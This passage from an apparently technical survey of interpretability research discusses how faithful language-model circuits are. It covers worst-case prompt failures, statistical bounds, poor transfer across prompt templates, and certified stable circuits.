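An average can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails. To look for them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the circuit's KL divergence from the model on all one million pairs:

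| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these contexts activate components outside the circuit that are dormant on other prompts. On docstring, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" although the clean prompt contained no such parameter. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, and it may help explain why the docstring circuit agreed with the model so rarely under resampling.

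The Greater-Than failures were milder. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. A large divergence was predictable in these cases because they paired a late clean year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted year of 01, which makes nearly all answers valid.

The averages in this table are at least as worrying as the maxima. If the model were certain of one word, a KL divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. But the test was harsher than usual, because the clean and corrupted prompts could differ in the object and the place as well as the names, while in the original IOI dataset they differ only in the names. Some of the divergence therefore reflects information about the sentence that the circuit was never meant to carry.

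A worst-case claim needs enough prompts to support it. The 99th percentile of a sample can easily fall below the true one, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly higher value from the sample as an upper bound. If they take the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent values, the bound fails only when at least $k$ of them lie below the true percentile. It therefore holds with probability

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, p) \le k - 1\big),$$

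where $p$ is 0.99 for the 99th percentile. Using the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound, 1,049 prompts are enough for 95% confidence. The million pairs reuse the same prompts and aren't independent, so the researchers count them as about 1,000 observations. Nor does the bound extend beyond the prompts in the dataset. The IOI dataset has only eight objects, and the result says nothing about a ninth.

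### Other wordings of the task

Scores vary even between prompts that share a template, as an earlier section described. When the template changes, the model may also use different components.

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits' edges. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates for IOI and Greater-Than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. In one case they report, patching a circuit found on one prompt to promote plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs on another.

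They tested whether sparse weights would help, using the models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different *tasks*, to a similar extent in one comparison. The sparser models may simply have been reusing a smaller set of components across all tasks.

Low overlap is suggestive, but a search can return different edges for the same mechanism, as the 30 EAP-IG circuits showed. A more direct test is to find a circuit on one version of a task and measure its faithfulness on another. Rai and colleagues did this with 32 versions of four tasks, varying the wording, the complexity or the kind of names. A transfer works if the circuit matches the target version's own circuit, within the noise level described earlier. These are the results for all 136 pairs of versions across three models:

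| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The drops could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where transfer failed in both directions, 0.55 where it worked in one direction and 0.54 where it worked in both.

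The many one-way results are ambiguous. The circuit for a harder version may contain everything the easier version needs plus extra parts, or the two versions may use partly different mechanisms. The seven two-way failures, only 5% of the pairs, are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

Including every version in the dataset can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues' circuit for a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.70 on boxes, against 0.60 for the box-only circuit, and matched the addition-only circuit's 0.92 on addition. Across their experiments, 88–99% of a mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits. A circuit with high faithfulness on a varied dataset may therefore contain two mechanisms side by side.

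Their remedy is to group prompts by which edges matter for them and search for a circuit in each group. They compared these groups with random splits of the same data. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping mostly separated the two versions, and in four cases the circuits clearly covered different versions. Random splits showed such a division in only two. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones, so the method helps mainly where the difference is already large.

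### Certificates of stability

One response to this sensitivity is to keep only components that survive changes to the dataset. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a search method on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, deleting each prompt with probability $p$. They keep a component if they can be confident that the search selects it with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. The resulting guarantee covers up to

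$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example.

If $r$ examples change, a random subset excludes all of them with probability $p^r$, in which case the changes don't affect the search. The changes can therefore lower a component's selection probability by at most $1 - p^r$, and the formula ensures that the selection probability stays above one half.

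That supports a slightly weaker claim than the theorem. Under the theorem, a certified component stays certified, which requires its selection probability to be above $\tau$ on the new dataset too. The defaults for image models, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, give $r = 1$. But if a search always selects a component unless one particular example is present, adding that example lowers the selection probability from 100% to 60%, and the component loses its certificate after a single change. The formula does guarantee that no component switches from certified "in" to certified "out".

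The guarantee is also narrow. With $\tau = 0.95$, protecting against 59 changes requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run. Rewriting a whole dataset in a new template would change every example, so the certificate doesn't cover the failures that Wu et al. and Rai et al. found.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. Anani and colleagues also report better accuracy on unfamiliar data, but their image results show why accuracy is the wrong measure of faithfulness. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, whereas a faithful circuit would have been wrong about as often as the classifier. Each circuit was given only images of the class it was meant to recognise, so a network that always answered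 "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles.

Stability under resampled data still matters, because a circuit that changes when one prompt changes is a poor basis for any claim. But if a search method misses the same redundant path on every subset of the data, the incomplete circuit can still be certified as stable.
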